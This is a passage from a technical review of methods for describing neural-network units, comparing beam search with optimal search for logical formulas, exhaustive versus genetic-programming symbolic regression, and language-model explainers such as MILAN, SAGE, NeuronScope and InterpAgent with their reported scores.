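The program starts by sorting the locations in the probing set, which for images are pixels. A location is *unique* if exactly one concept holds there and *shared* if several do. No formula can hold where there are no concepts at all, because of the assumption about connectives. The IoU of any formula is therefore

IoU = (Iᵤ + Iₛ) ÷ (N + Eᵤ + Eₛ)

N is the number of locations where the unit fires. I is the number of those locations where the formula also holds, and E is the number of locations where the formula holds but the unit doesn't fire. The subscripts stand for unique and shared.

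This is the usual IoU with its terms split up. The split helps because unique locations behave predictably:

- OR adds together the unique locations of the two parts.
- AND removes all of them, since a location with only one concept can't satisfy two.
- AND NOT leaves those of the first part unchanged.

The program can therefore update these counts by arithmetic, without going back to the images.

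For shared locations, the exact overlap between two concepts is unknown, but the totals limit it. Suppose a unit fires on ten shared locations, of which concept A covers six and concept B covers seven. Since 6 + 7 = 13, A and B must overlap on at least three of the ten, and they can't overlap on more than the six that A covers. "A AND B" therefore covers between three and six locations, and "A OR B" covers between seven and ten. The same reasoning applies to the extra locations, and together the limits give the highest and lowest possible IoU.

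In the example with sixteen inputs, these limits determine the answer completely. The unit fires on four locations, all shared. "Colour word" and "political text" each cover all four, so their conjunction does too. Joining them with AND removes inputs 6 to 12, which are unique. The only other shared location is input 5, where "political text" doesn't hold. The conjunction therefore covers exactly the four firing locations, and the program can calculate that its IoU is 1 before testing it on any input.

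#### Discarding formulas that can't win

The program also needs an upper limit on how well a partial formula could score after more concepts are added. It finds the concepts that overlap most with the unit's activity and assumes the best case, in which each one covers new locations where the unit fires and none where it doesn't. If formulas could grow indefinitely, this best-case score would approach 1 for every partial formula and be useless as a limit. La Rosa and Gilpin allow at most three concepts in their tests, so a formula with one concept can gain at most two more.

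The search then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the partial formula with the highest upper limit from a queue.
2. It recalculates the limit image by image, which is slower but more precise than using totals for the whole probing set.
3. If the formula can still grow, it adds every possible extension to the queue. If the formula is complete, it calculates the exact IoU.
4. It discards everything whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far.

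The search stops when the queue is empty. La Rosa and Gilpin prove that a formula's score always lies between its lower and upper limits. The program therefore discards a formula only if another is certain to score higher, and it examines all the rest.

The guarantee applies to the score on the probing set and to the formulas the assumptions allow. It removes optimization error but not approximation or estimation error. "(red AND car) OR (white AND dog)" is still outside the language, and an unrepresentative set of images can still give the wrong formula the highest score.

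### How much beam search misses

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the method on 50 random neurons from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise types of scene. The beam had a width of 5, and a neuron counted as firing on its top 0.5 per cent of activations. They used three collections of labelled images, with 25 concepts in Cityscapes, 847 in ADE20K and 1,198 in Broden. Concepts overlap only in Broden. These are the averages per neuron:

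| Images | Formulas scored: beam | Formulas scored: optimal | Seconds: beam | Seconds: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 716 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| ADE20K | 37,979 | 1 | 450 | 91 |
| Broden | 53,775 | 47 | 5,929 | 5,768 |

Without overlaps there are no shared locations, so the limits are exact and the program only has to score the best formula. On Broden, the program scored 47 formulas per neuron but calculated limits for about 128 million. Searching all 512 neurons in the layer would take about 34 days on the single graphics card that La Rosa and Gilpin used. They also used the limits to speed up beam search by skipping formulas that couldn't enter the beam. This returns the same formulas as ordinary beam search and took 123 seconds per neuron on Broden.

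They then compared the optimal formulas with those from beam search, using Broden and three networks:

| Network | Neurons with different formulas | Average IoU of those neurons: beam | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

La Rosa and Gilpin call all of these beam search results non-optimal, but some have the same IoU as the optimal formula and differ only in how they connect the concepts. If we exclude these, beam search missed a formula with a higher IoU for about 7 per cent of neurons in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 28 per cent in DenseNet-161.

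The gains in IoU are small, and the averages in the table cover only the neurons whose formulas differ. Across all the neurons in a layer, the average gain is about 0.001 or less. The total shortfall from a perfect score is more than 0.9, so a weak search explains almost none of it for formulas of this length. Changing the language made far more difference than perfecting the search. In Mu and Andreas's experiment, allowing formulas of ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU by 0.04.

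This may not hold for longer formulas, because a beam search has more chances to discard a partial formula that the best one builds on. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only formulas of up to three concepts, and they warn that their method could become infeasible for longer ones. But Mu and Andreas used a beam twice as wide, which should miss less.

#### Small gains and different descriptions

The wording can change much more than the score. These are three of the pairs that La Rosa and Gilpin list:

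| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Optimal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
| AlexNet, 21 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.0281 | (waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor | 0.0313 |
| ResNet-18, 45 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |

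For neuron 56, the optimal formula describes dining room furniture, while beam search returns a formula that includes lamps of all kinds. Beam search fails here in the same way as in the example with sixteen inputs. "Table OR chair" can't have been among the five formulas it kept, or the next round would have found the optimal formula.

The two formulas for the AlexNet neuron describe streets and indoor floors, and a researcher would draw quite different conclusions from them. But their scores differ by 0.003, which is little reason to trust either one, and another sample of images might well reverse their order. Both scores are also below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. For neuron 45, the choice between garages and manufactured homes looks arbitrary.

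A concept that adds little to the IoU can still matter to someone using the formula. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that fires on water that isn't blue and contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the network and several others changed their answer to "grotto". Predicting this change depended on the "NOT blue" part of the formula. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also detected igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". Mu and Andreas made these pictures by hand for selected neurons, so the examples show that some formulas support such predictions but not how many do.

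Optimality doesn't help in choosing between two formulas with the same IoU. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the probing set shows one. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which La Rosa and Gilpin treat as a correction. It is less misleading, but both formulas hold on the same locations and so have the same IoU.

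#### Where the optimal search slows down

The method is slowest for neurons that no formula describes well, because many formulas then have similar limits and the program can discard few of them. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only on neurons that score above 0.04.

Data with few unique locations are also a problem, because they make the limits loose. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of Mu and Andreas's network for comparing sentences, where the concepts are mostly words and parts of speech. Almost every pair of sentences contains several of these concepts, so nearly all the inputs are shared. A guarantee is therefore harder to get for text than for images.

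### Genetic programming against a complete list

Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, made a similar comparison for equations. They used two datasets with one input variable each. One describes friction in rough pipes, and the other relates the acceleration of matter in galaxies to the acceleration that the visible stars and gas would produce. Because the data are real measurements, there is no known correct equation, but there is a best-fitting equation of any given length.

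To find it, the researchers listed every equation of up to 12 nodes built from basic arithmetic, reciprocals and powers. Many of these are the same function in different forms. For example, p₁(x + p₂) and p₁x + p₂ describe the same straight lines, because the constants can take any value. A program that rewrites equations into a standard form removed most of these duplicates and left 1,083,803 equations. The researchers then fitted the constants of each one, starting from up to 340 random points. For the galaxy data, this took about five days on 320 processor cores.

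They compared the results with TinyGP, a simple genetic programming system. Each run evolved 100 equations for 250 generations, so it evaluated about 25,000 equations. With limits of 10 and 12 nodes, none of the 50 runs on either dataset found the best equation. The researchers also tested Operon, a state-of-the-art system, on the pipe data, and it didn't find the best equation either. These are the mean squared errors for the pipe data, multiplied by 1,000:

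| Maximum length | Best possible | TinyGP: best run | TinyGP: average | Operon: best run | Operon: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 2.70 | 4.80 | 7.56 | 2.86 | 8.57 |
| 12 nodes | 1.46 | 2.01 | 5.39 | 1.68 | 2.51 |

With 12 nodes, an average TinyGP run had more than three times the smallest possible error. Unlike beam search on image neurons, genetic programming fell far short of the accuracy possible in its language.

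#### Repeated equations

Only 10 to 20 per cent of the equations that a run visited were unique after simplification, so much of the search was wasted on repeats. On the pipe data, about half the equations in a generation simplified to a constant. There are many ways to write a constant, such as p₁ + p₂, and a constant fits these data better than most other equations, so it tends to survive.

Kronberger and colleagues also compared TinyGP with an idealized random search, which draws equations from the finished list without repeats. With a limit of 10 nodes and an easy error target, half of the random searches succeeded after about 100 equations, while TinyGP needed about 600. Across all their tests, they estimate that genetic programming visited roughly ten times as many equations as random search for the same chance of success.

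This comparison leaves out the computation needed to fit constants. TinyGP fits each equation once and stops after ten steps, while the exhaustive method may restart the fitting hundreds of times. When the researchers counted function evaluations instead of equations, genetic programming was much faster. The quick fitting may also explain some of TinyGP's failures, since a run could reject the best equation because its constants were poorly fitted. The experiment doesn't separate these cases from runs that never reached the best equation.

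The short length limits may also put genetic programming at a disadvantage. When Kronberger and colleagues raised the limit to 20 nodes, the best TinyGP run reached an error of 1.30, lower than any equation of 12 nodes can achieve. Many runs found long equations that simplified to 12 nodes or fewer and had an error below 2, though none of these was the best equation within 12 nodes. This fits Cranmer's observation that PySR sometimes reaches good formulas through redundant ones. Kronberger and colleagues say it is unclear whether preventing repeats would help or hinder the search.

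They didn't test PySR, which maintains far larger populations, and they don't know whether repetition is as common with several variables or with the more typical limits of up to 100 nodes. Their results therefore can't show how often PySR misses the best formula for part of a neural network. However, many runs can reach roughly the same error without finding the best formula the language allows. On the galaxy data with 12 nodes, for example, the TinyGP runs ended with very similar scores, all short of the optimum.

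#### Leaving out duplicates from the start

The earlier paper *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues, 2021) describes a language designed to contain as few equivalent formulas as possible. Its grammar allows xy + xz but not the equivalent x(y + z), and eᶻeʸ but not eᶻ⁺ʸ. The program detects remaining duplicates, such as xy and yx, by giving equivalent expressions the same code number. The program was competitive with genetic programming on many noiseless benchmark problems, and it always returns the same answer for the same data.

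To keep the language small, the grammar also leaves out some formulas that have no equivalent within it, such as sin(log x). Kammerer and colleagues consider such nested functions too complex for practical use. If the right formula contains one, the method avoids a possible optimization error but is guaranteed to make an approximation error.

### What NP-hardness does and doesn't imply

A fast method that always finds the best equation probably doesn't exist. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved that such a method would also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

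Their proof starts from the *unbounded subset sum problem*, which asks whether some given whole numbers can add up to a target if each may be used any number of times. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 but not to 29. The second case can be written as symbolic regression on a dataset with a single data point, whose inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15 and whose output is 29, with addition as the only operation allowed. Every equation then gives a sum of the three numbers, as x₁ + x₁ + x₂ gives 6 + 6 + 10 = 22, so an equation with zero error exists only if some sum equals the target. A program that always found the best equation would therefore solve every unbounded subset sum problem.

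Virgolin and Pissis show that the result still holds if equations can contain constants. They add a second data point whose inputs and output are all 0, which forces any added constant to be 0. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that this proof has a notable limitation and offers another proof, based on the problem of connecting points in a network using links with the smallest total weight.

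The theorem has little bearing on short descriptions, because Virgolin and Pissis set no limit on length and no penalty for complexity. A large target can require a very long sum. If logical formulas are limited to three concepts, their number grows only with the cube of the number of available concepts, so trying them all takes polynomial time, but that can still mean trying 15 billion formulas.

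The search becomes hard again if the length limit can grow with the list of concepts. Deciding whether some k concepts joined by OR hold on exactly the inputs where a unit fires includes the *set cover problem*, which is also NP-hard. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a typical neuron may be much easier. La Rosa and Gilpin found the best three-concept formula for every neuron they tested, averaging under three hours per neuron. So NP-hardness alone is not a good explanation for a neuron's low score.

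### Systematic search of small equations

If good descriptions are short, a program can concentrate on small formulas and search them thoroughly. Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, store each repeated part of a formula only once, so more formulas count as small. For example, x⁴ + x³ can be written as a tree with five operators: one addition, one multiplication and three squarings. The equivalent x²(x² + x) needs four, or three if both uses of x² point to the same node.

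The program draws up to 200,000 random skeletons, which specify how the nodes connect but not which operators they contain. It then tries every choice of operators for each skeleton. Unlike genetic programming, this search doesn't rely on good formulas resembling one another.

The program still covers only part of the space. The researchers' formula gives about 100 million ways to construct a skeleton with one variable, one constant and five intermediate nodes, though many lead to the same skeleton. In one test, the program recovered x⁴ + x³ + x² + x but missed sin(x) + sin(x² + x), which is shorter as a tree. Kahlmeyer and colleagues traced the failure to the random draw, which hadn't included the necessary skeleton. Drawing more skeletons raised the success rate but took longer.

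For larger formulas, the program adds new variables to the data. For example, if z stands for x₁/x₂, then (x₁x₂² + x₁)/x₂ becomes x₁x₂ + z, which is small enough to find. The program searches for useful variables by testing whether each candidate helps an ordinary polynomial fit the data. On 130 benchmark problems with known answers, the combined method recovered more formulas on average than the 14 established methods in the benchmark, including those based on genetic programming, and handled noise better.

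A new variable, like a new operator or concept, enlarges the search, so it has to be well chosen. Kahlmeyer and colleagues can test candidates with little computation because the polynomial fit shows whether a variable helps before the program has found the rest of the formula.

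## Searching natural language with language models

Beam search and exhaustive search build candidates from a fixed list of parts, so a program can generate the next candidate by rule. English has no such list, so a method that searches it has to use a language model, called the explainer, to generate descriptions. The method can return only descriptions that the explainer generates. These are a small part of what English allows, and they depend on the model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt.

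Asking more than once helps, up to a point. If each attempt has probability p of producing a good description, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt by the explainer has an independent probability p of producing the right kind of description, more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. With p = 0.2, that chance is 20 per cent for one attempt, 67 per cent for five and over 99 per cent for 25. With p = 0.001, it is only 2.5 per cent for 25 attempts. If the explainer never produces the right kind of description, p is 0 and more attempts won't help.

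### A single attempt

In its simplest form, Bills and colleagues' method makes one attempt, and the score comes too late to influence the wording.

A single attempt to describe a neuron can easily produce a poor description. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows five descriptions that an explainer wrote for the same neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored by correlation as in Bills and colleagues' method.

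| Description, in short | Score |
|---|---|
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The average is 0.25. A researcher who saw only the first description might well conclude that the neuron was too complicated to describe, even though it has a short, accurate description.

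Stronger explainers usually do better on a single attempt. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated descriptions from Neuronpedia for 300 features in each of six layers. For their main measure, *generative accuracy*, a language model writes new sentences from the description, and the score is the share that raise the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. Averaged over the six layers, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini scored 27 per cent, those by GPT-5 41 per cent and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 43 per cent. In one layer, GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. All three models wrote in English about the same features, so some of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall was optimization error.

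### Choosing among many proposals

MILAN, an early method for image networks, chooses a neuron's description from 50 candidates. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* because people's descriptions of neurons are often accurate but too general. For example, people described one neuron as "text" although it responded specifically to text on screens.

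For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions responsible. One model, trained on descriptions by people, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the words d. A second model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron. Beam search on the first model supplies the candidates, and MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

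log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where λ = 0.2. Suppose the first model gives "text" a probability of 0.10 and "text on screens" 0.08. On that basis alone, "text" would win. But if people use "text" for one neuron in 50 and "text on screens" for one in 2,000, the full scores are −1.52 and −1.01, and the more specific description wins.

When λ is 1, this quantity is called *pointwise mutual information*. Bayes' rule shows what λ does:

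log p(d | E) − λ log p(d) = log p(E | d) + (1 − λ) log p(d) − log p(E)

The last term is the same for every description. With λ = 1, only the first term matters, which is how well the description predicts the regions. With λ = 0.2, MILAN also applies most of a penalty for unusual wording, much as symbolic regression penalizes long formulas. Hernandez and colleagues reduced λ because the full version avoided common words such as "the" and produced clumsy English. (The equation assumes that the two models' probabilities are consistent with each other, which is only roughly true of models trained separately.)

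On four networks that MILAN hadn't seen in training, its agreement with human descriptions was 0.31 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Taking the most probable description instead gave 0.27 to 0.34. Reranking helped, but it can't produce a good description when all 50 candidates are bad. MILAN described brass instruments as "noodle dishes", for instance. It also never checks a candidate against the neuron, which it uses only to select the 15 images.

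#### Scoring each proposal against the neuron

Choi and colleagues at the research organization Transluce check each candidate description. Their explainer writes up to 50 descriptions per neuron, each based on a different random selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts. A small language model trained as a simulator then uses each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 other excerpts, and the researchers keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual activations. Broad descriptions can score well because 20 of those excerpts are strong activators and only five are random. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, for about five cents per neuron.

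The average score of the best description followed a power law in the number of attempts, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Choi and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 25 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

The plateau mostly reflected which descriptions GPT-4o-mini tended to propose, rather than the best that English can do. Training the model on its own winning descriptions raised the plateau, and the trained version needed only 50 attempts to match the score that the original would have needed 150 to reach. Both versions wrote in English and the same simulator scored them, so neither the language nor the scoring explains the difference. Both plateaus are extrapolated from a finite number of attempts.

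Variety among the proposals seems to matter as much as their number. Scores fell when the prompt contained more worked examples or asked the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect both changes made the proposals more similar.

Their descriptions also scored better than those of a human expert, at 0.61 against 0.55 on 100 neurons. But the automated method searched more, trying 25 descriptions per neuron while the expert tried about three. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, which took 3.6 minutes per neuron. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, both scores fell, but the automated descriptions still scored better, at 0.38 against 0.34. OpenAI had earlier found that human descriptions scored better, using GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2.

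#### Training the explainer on activations

Another approach is to make good proposals more likely. The explainer that He and colleagues trained receives a feature's direction inside the model instead of example texts. During training it writes six descriptions of each feature, and a second model writes four texts from each description. The description whose texts activate the feature most becomes a positive example, and a worse one becomes a negative example. After training, a single attempt by the explainer had an average generative accuracy of 49 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5, a far larger model.

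The training reward is close to the test, which probably explains part of this result, even though the researchers used different prompts for the two. When they trained with ten candidates per feature instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. He and colleagues suggest that selecting for high activations makes descriptions too narrow, which is the known bias of tests that use generated texts.

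### Testing descriptions on new inputs

All of these methods choose descriptions that fit the examples they already have or, in training, texts that match the description. A third group also designs experiments to find where a description fails.

MAIA, a 2024 system for explaining units in image networks, gives a vision-language model tools for running experiments. According to a version of its instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026), the model can retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to any of them. If the top images all show dogs on grass, for example, the model could remove the grass from one and see whether the activation drops. It writes each experiment as a short program, looks at the results and revises its hypotheses, for up to 25 rounds.

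Such a system can fail in ways that a single prompt can't. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA with GPT-4o produced no description for about 30 neurons on the first run. Other vision-language models often wrote code that didn't run or lost track of the images.

#### SAGE and its four decisions

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied a similar idea to SAE features in language models. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging:

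1. It reads the ten excerpts that activate the feature most and proposes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should leave the feature inactive.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a new text as a test.
3. The program runs the text through the language model and measures the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 makes one of four decisions. It can *accept* the hypothesis if the activation matches the prediction, or *reject* it if repeated tests fail. If the match is partial, it can *refine* the hypothesis and write a new test. If the result contradicts the prediction, it can *refute*, which, despite the name, means keeping the hypothesis and trying a different text.
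5. The cycle continues until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or the program reaches a limit on rounds. GPT-5 then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final description.

The "refute" decision is useful because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, such as a badly written text. Accepting several hypotheses lets SAGE describe polysemantic features.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten random features from each of four layers in three models, 120 features in all. For comparison, GPT-5 also wrote a description of each feature in one attempt, using the same ten excerpts. Besides generative accuracy, they measured *predictive accuracy*, which is their name for a simulation score. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI:

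| Layer | Generative: one attempt | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: one attempt | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The rise from 0.12 to 0.67 in layer 23 is the largest in any of the twelve layers. With only ten features per layer, one feature can move a layer's average by up to 0.1, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one row. Generative accuracy rose in every layer, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. Average predictive accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71, though it stayed the same in one layer.

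Generative accuracy probably improved more because it is measured much like SAGE's own tests, in which GPT-5 writes a text from a hypothesis and checks whether the feature fires. A description can do well on such tests by becoming narrower, but narrowing alone should have made the descriptions worse at predicting activations on existing texts, and they did not get worse.

In one attempt to describe a feature in Qwen3-4B, GPT-5 said it detected English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested that description on "won't" and "don't", and the feature didn't fire on either. The final description limits the feature to the ending of "can't".

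Suppose all ten original excerpts contained "can't". Both descriptions then have an IoU of 1 on those excerpts, and rereading or rewording would not separate them. Adding the two new texts leaves the narrow description at 1 and lowers the broad one to 10/12, or 0.83. The explainer had already found the right description, but the original probing set contained no evidence for preferring it.

Some improvements are less clear. For a feature that fires on programming code for locks, the one-attempt description already mentioned multithreading. SAGE tested a sentence about locking a door and added that ordinary uses of "lock" don't activate the feature. This rules out a possible misreading, but few readers would have applied the original description to doors.

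#### Separate descriptions for separate triggers

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed a similar loop for polysemantic neurons. GPT-4o first writes a description of everything that might activate the neuron and splits it into individual conditions. A program groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each of these for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight new candidates based on the earlier versions and their scores, and the loop keeps the highest-scoring one.

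In experiments on 200 neurons from each of twelve layers, the rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10. For example, the average rose from 0.517 to 0.619 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Scores levelled off after about five rounds.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from feedback. The search made 40 attempts, in five rounds of eight candidates, while the comparison used the first description unrevised. Choi and colleagues' results show that trying 40 descriptions without feedback would also have raised the score. The final scores may also be somewhat inflated if they come from the same excerpts used to select candidates. When Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 descriptions, its score was on average 0.04 lower on fresh excerpts.

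The grouping step also limits what the rewriting can achieve, because rewriting can only improve the conditions that remain after grouping. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the first draft mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute". Grouping removed these conditions, and all six final descriptions concern symbols, comments and faulty code. The neuron may never have responded to "calculate" in any meaningful way, but after the grouping there was no way to find out.

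### Does repeated refinement improve descriptions?

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports the largest comparison. Its system, InterpAgent, writes a description of an SAE feature in one attempt, then refines it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. It then ranks the versions on seven measures and selects the one with the best average rank.

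One of the refined versions was the best for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement is consistently better than a single attempt.

But four refined versions are competing against one original. If all five were equally good, each would win 20 per cent of the time, and one of the refined versions would win 80 per cent of the time. The appendix gives the winners by round, as percentages of features:

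| Explainer, layer | Features | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally good | – | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
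| GPT-4o-mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

The results for Gemini are almost exactly what we would expect if the descriptions were equally good. With Claude, the original won for 10 of 60 features, compared with an expected 12, a difference that chance alone often causes. With GPT-4o-mini, the original won far more often than any single refinement. The first refinement won least often, which suggests that it usually made the description worse.

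However, the loop can stop before the fourth round. If it often did, there were fewer refined versions to choose from and the baseline would be below 80 per cent, which would make the results for Gemini and Claude look somewhat better.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also write that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. The table supports this only for Gemini. With the other two explainers, the winner came from rounds three and four more often than from rounds one and two.

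Refinement may still be useful despite these figures, which count how often each version came first, not how much better it was. Some individual improvements look real. One feature's original description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, while the refined versions correctly described the texts as informal French. Texts written from the original description activated the feature no more than their controls did, while texts written from the best refinement clearly activated it more than theirs.

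The same feature also shows how noisy the ranking is. The first and third refinements describe it in almost the same way, as detecting informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. But the texts that should have activated the feature did so 2.24 standard deviations more strongly than the controls for the first refinement, and 0.72 standard deviations less strongly for the third. Each version has its own small set of test texts, so a version can rank highest because of which texts it happened to get. Testing the original and final versions on the same new texts would be a better comparison.

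For each feature, InterpAgent makes 13 language model calls instead of one and costs about 34 times as much, though still under one cent with GPT-4o-mini. The experiments on SAGE, NeuronScope and InterpAgent all compare a loop with a much cheaper method, so none of them shows whether the loop is better than spending the same amount on independent attempts and keeping the best.

### How to spend a larger budget

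Starting with more hypotheses seems to bring diminishing returns. Han and colleagues found that SAGE's predictive accuracy was 0.648 with 5 initial hypotheses, 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. They note that the additional hypotheses were often redundant, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding about variety.

An explainer that works in a loop has to run its experiments successfully as well as form good hypotheses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared several models that had up to three rounds to explain components of a network. Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a supported hypothesis most reliably and gave the most accurate explanations. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but many of them failed to run, so it settled on a hypothesis least often of the commercial models.

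There is less evidence about how many test inputs a search needs, but the choice of examples strongly affects scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how consistent the scores were on a scale where 1 means every feature keeps its score and values near 0 mean a feature's scores are no more alike than those of different features.

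When the explainer was switched between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the consistency of detection scores was 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models studied. When the explainer stayed the same but saw a different random set of activating examples, consistency was only 0.18 and 0.07. For simulation scores, it was slightly below zero. The top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would. The average score over all features hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the inconsistency.

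Both explainers were inexpensive models, so the study doesn't show how much a much stronger one would change the scores. It does suggest that a loop that compares descriptions on a handful of examples can easily pick the wrong one. If a new draw of examples can reorder the features almost completely, a small rise in score between two rounds is weak evidence that the new description is better. Scoring the same descriptions on several independent draws may therefore be a better use of computation than another round of rewriting.

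### What more search can't repair

A search fails if the explainer never produces the right description, however many attempts it makes. In an example from He et al., GPT-5 described a feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text full of such verbs didn't activate the feature at all. Their own explainer described it as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with several such titles activated it strongly. Repeated attempts with GPT-5 might have produced the same description, but if all its descriptions had been about grammar, choosing the best one wouldn't have helped.

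A loop has an advantage here because the explainer can use a failed test as a signal to try a different description, though it still has to generate one. A better explainer or different examples in the prompt can change which descriptions it can generate, whereas reranking only chooses among those already generated.

Patterns missing from the examples are harder to deal with. Take Zhang and Wang's hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and suppose the ten strongest excerpts all mention Socrates. An explainer would propose "mentions of Socrates" and test it. New texts about Socrates would activate the feature, and texts about Plato wouldn't. Every test would support the description, and nothing would prompt the explainer to write a test text about Los Angeles.

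To find an omission like this, the explainer has to test a text that activates the unit but that the description doesn't cover. Random texts could reveal the omission, but very few would mention Los Angeles.

Even a large collection of texts can miss a unit's strongest triggers. The text with the "Hates" titles raised its feature's activation to 12.4, while the highest in Neuronpedia's records was 3.0. An explainer that relied on those records would have had only comparatively weak examples.

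Relying on the strongest examples has the same drawback as Network Dissection's cut-off. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behavior they wanted to understand depended on activations below the range their descriptions covered. The neurons they studied can have negative activations, so they described the positive and negative extremes separately. One neuron's highest activations came from phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern", and its most negative ones came from places in the Pacific Northwest. A search that used only the positive examples could find a perfect description of them and still miss the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

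## When several explanations fit equally well

Even if a search finds an explanation with a perfect score, a researcher may not know whether it is right, because another explanation may score just as well. How much this matters depends on how the tied explanations differ.

Sometimes equally good explanations differ only in wording. "Colour word AND political text" always holds on the same inputs as "political text AND colour word". A program can often recognize such pairs by rewriting both in a standard form, and a researcher loses nothing by picking either.

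Explanations can also agree on every input in the probing set but make different predictions on other inputs. In the example with sixteen inputs, removing inputs 5 to 12 leaves "colour word", "political text" and their conjunction tied at an IoU of 1. Putting back input 6, a colour word outside politics, lowers "colour word" to 0.8 and leaves the other two at 1. Putting back input 9, a political text without a colour word, lowers "political text" to 0.8. Together, these two inputs single out the conjunction. Adding more texts like the remaining eight would not break the tie, no matter how many were added.

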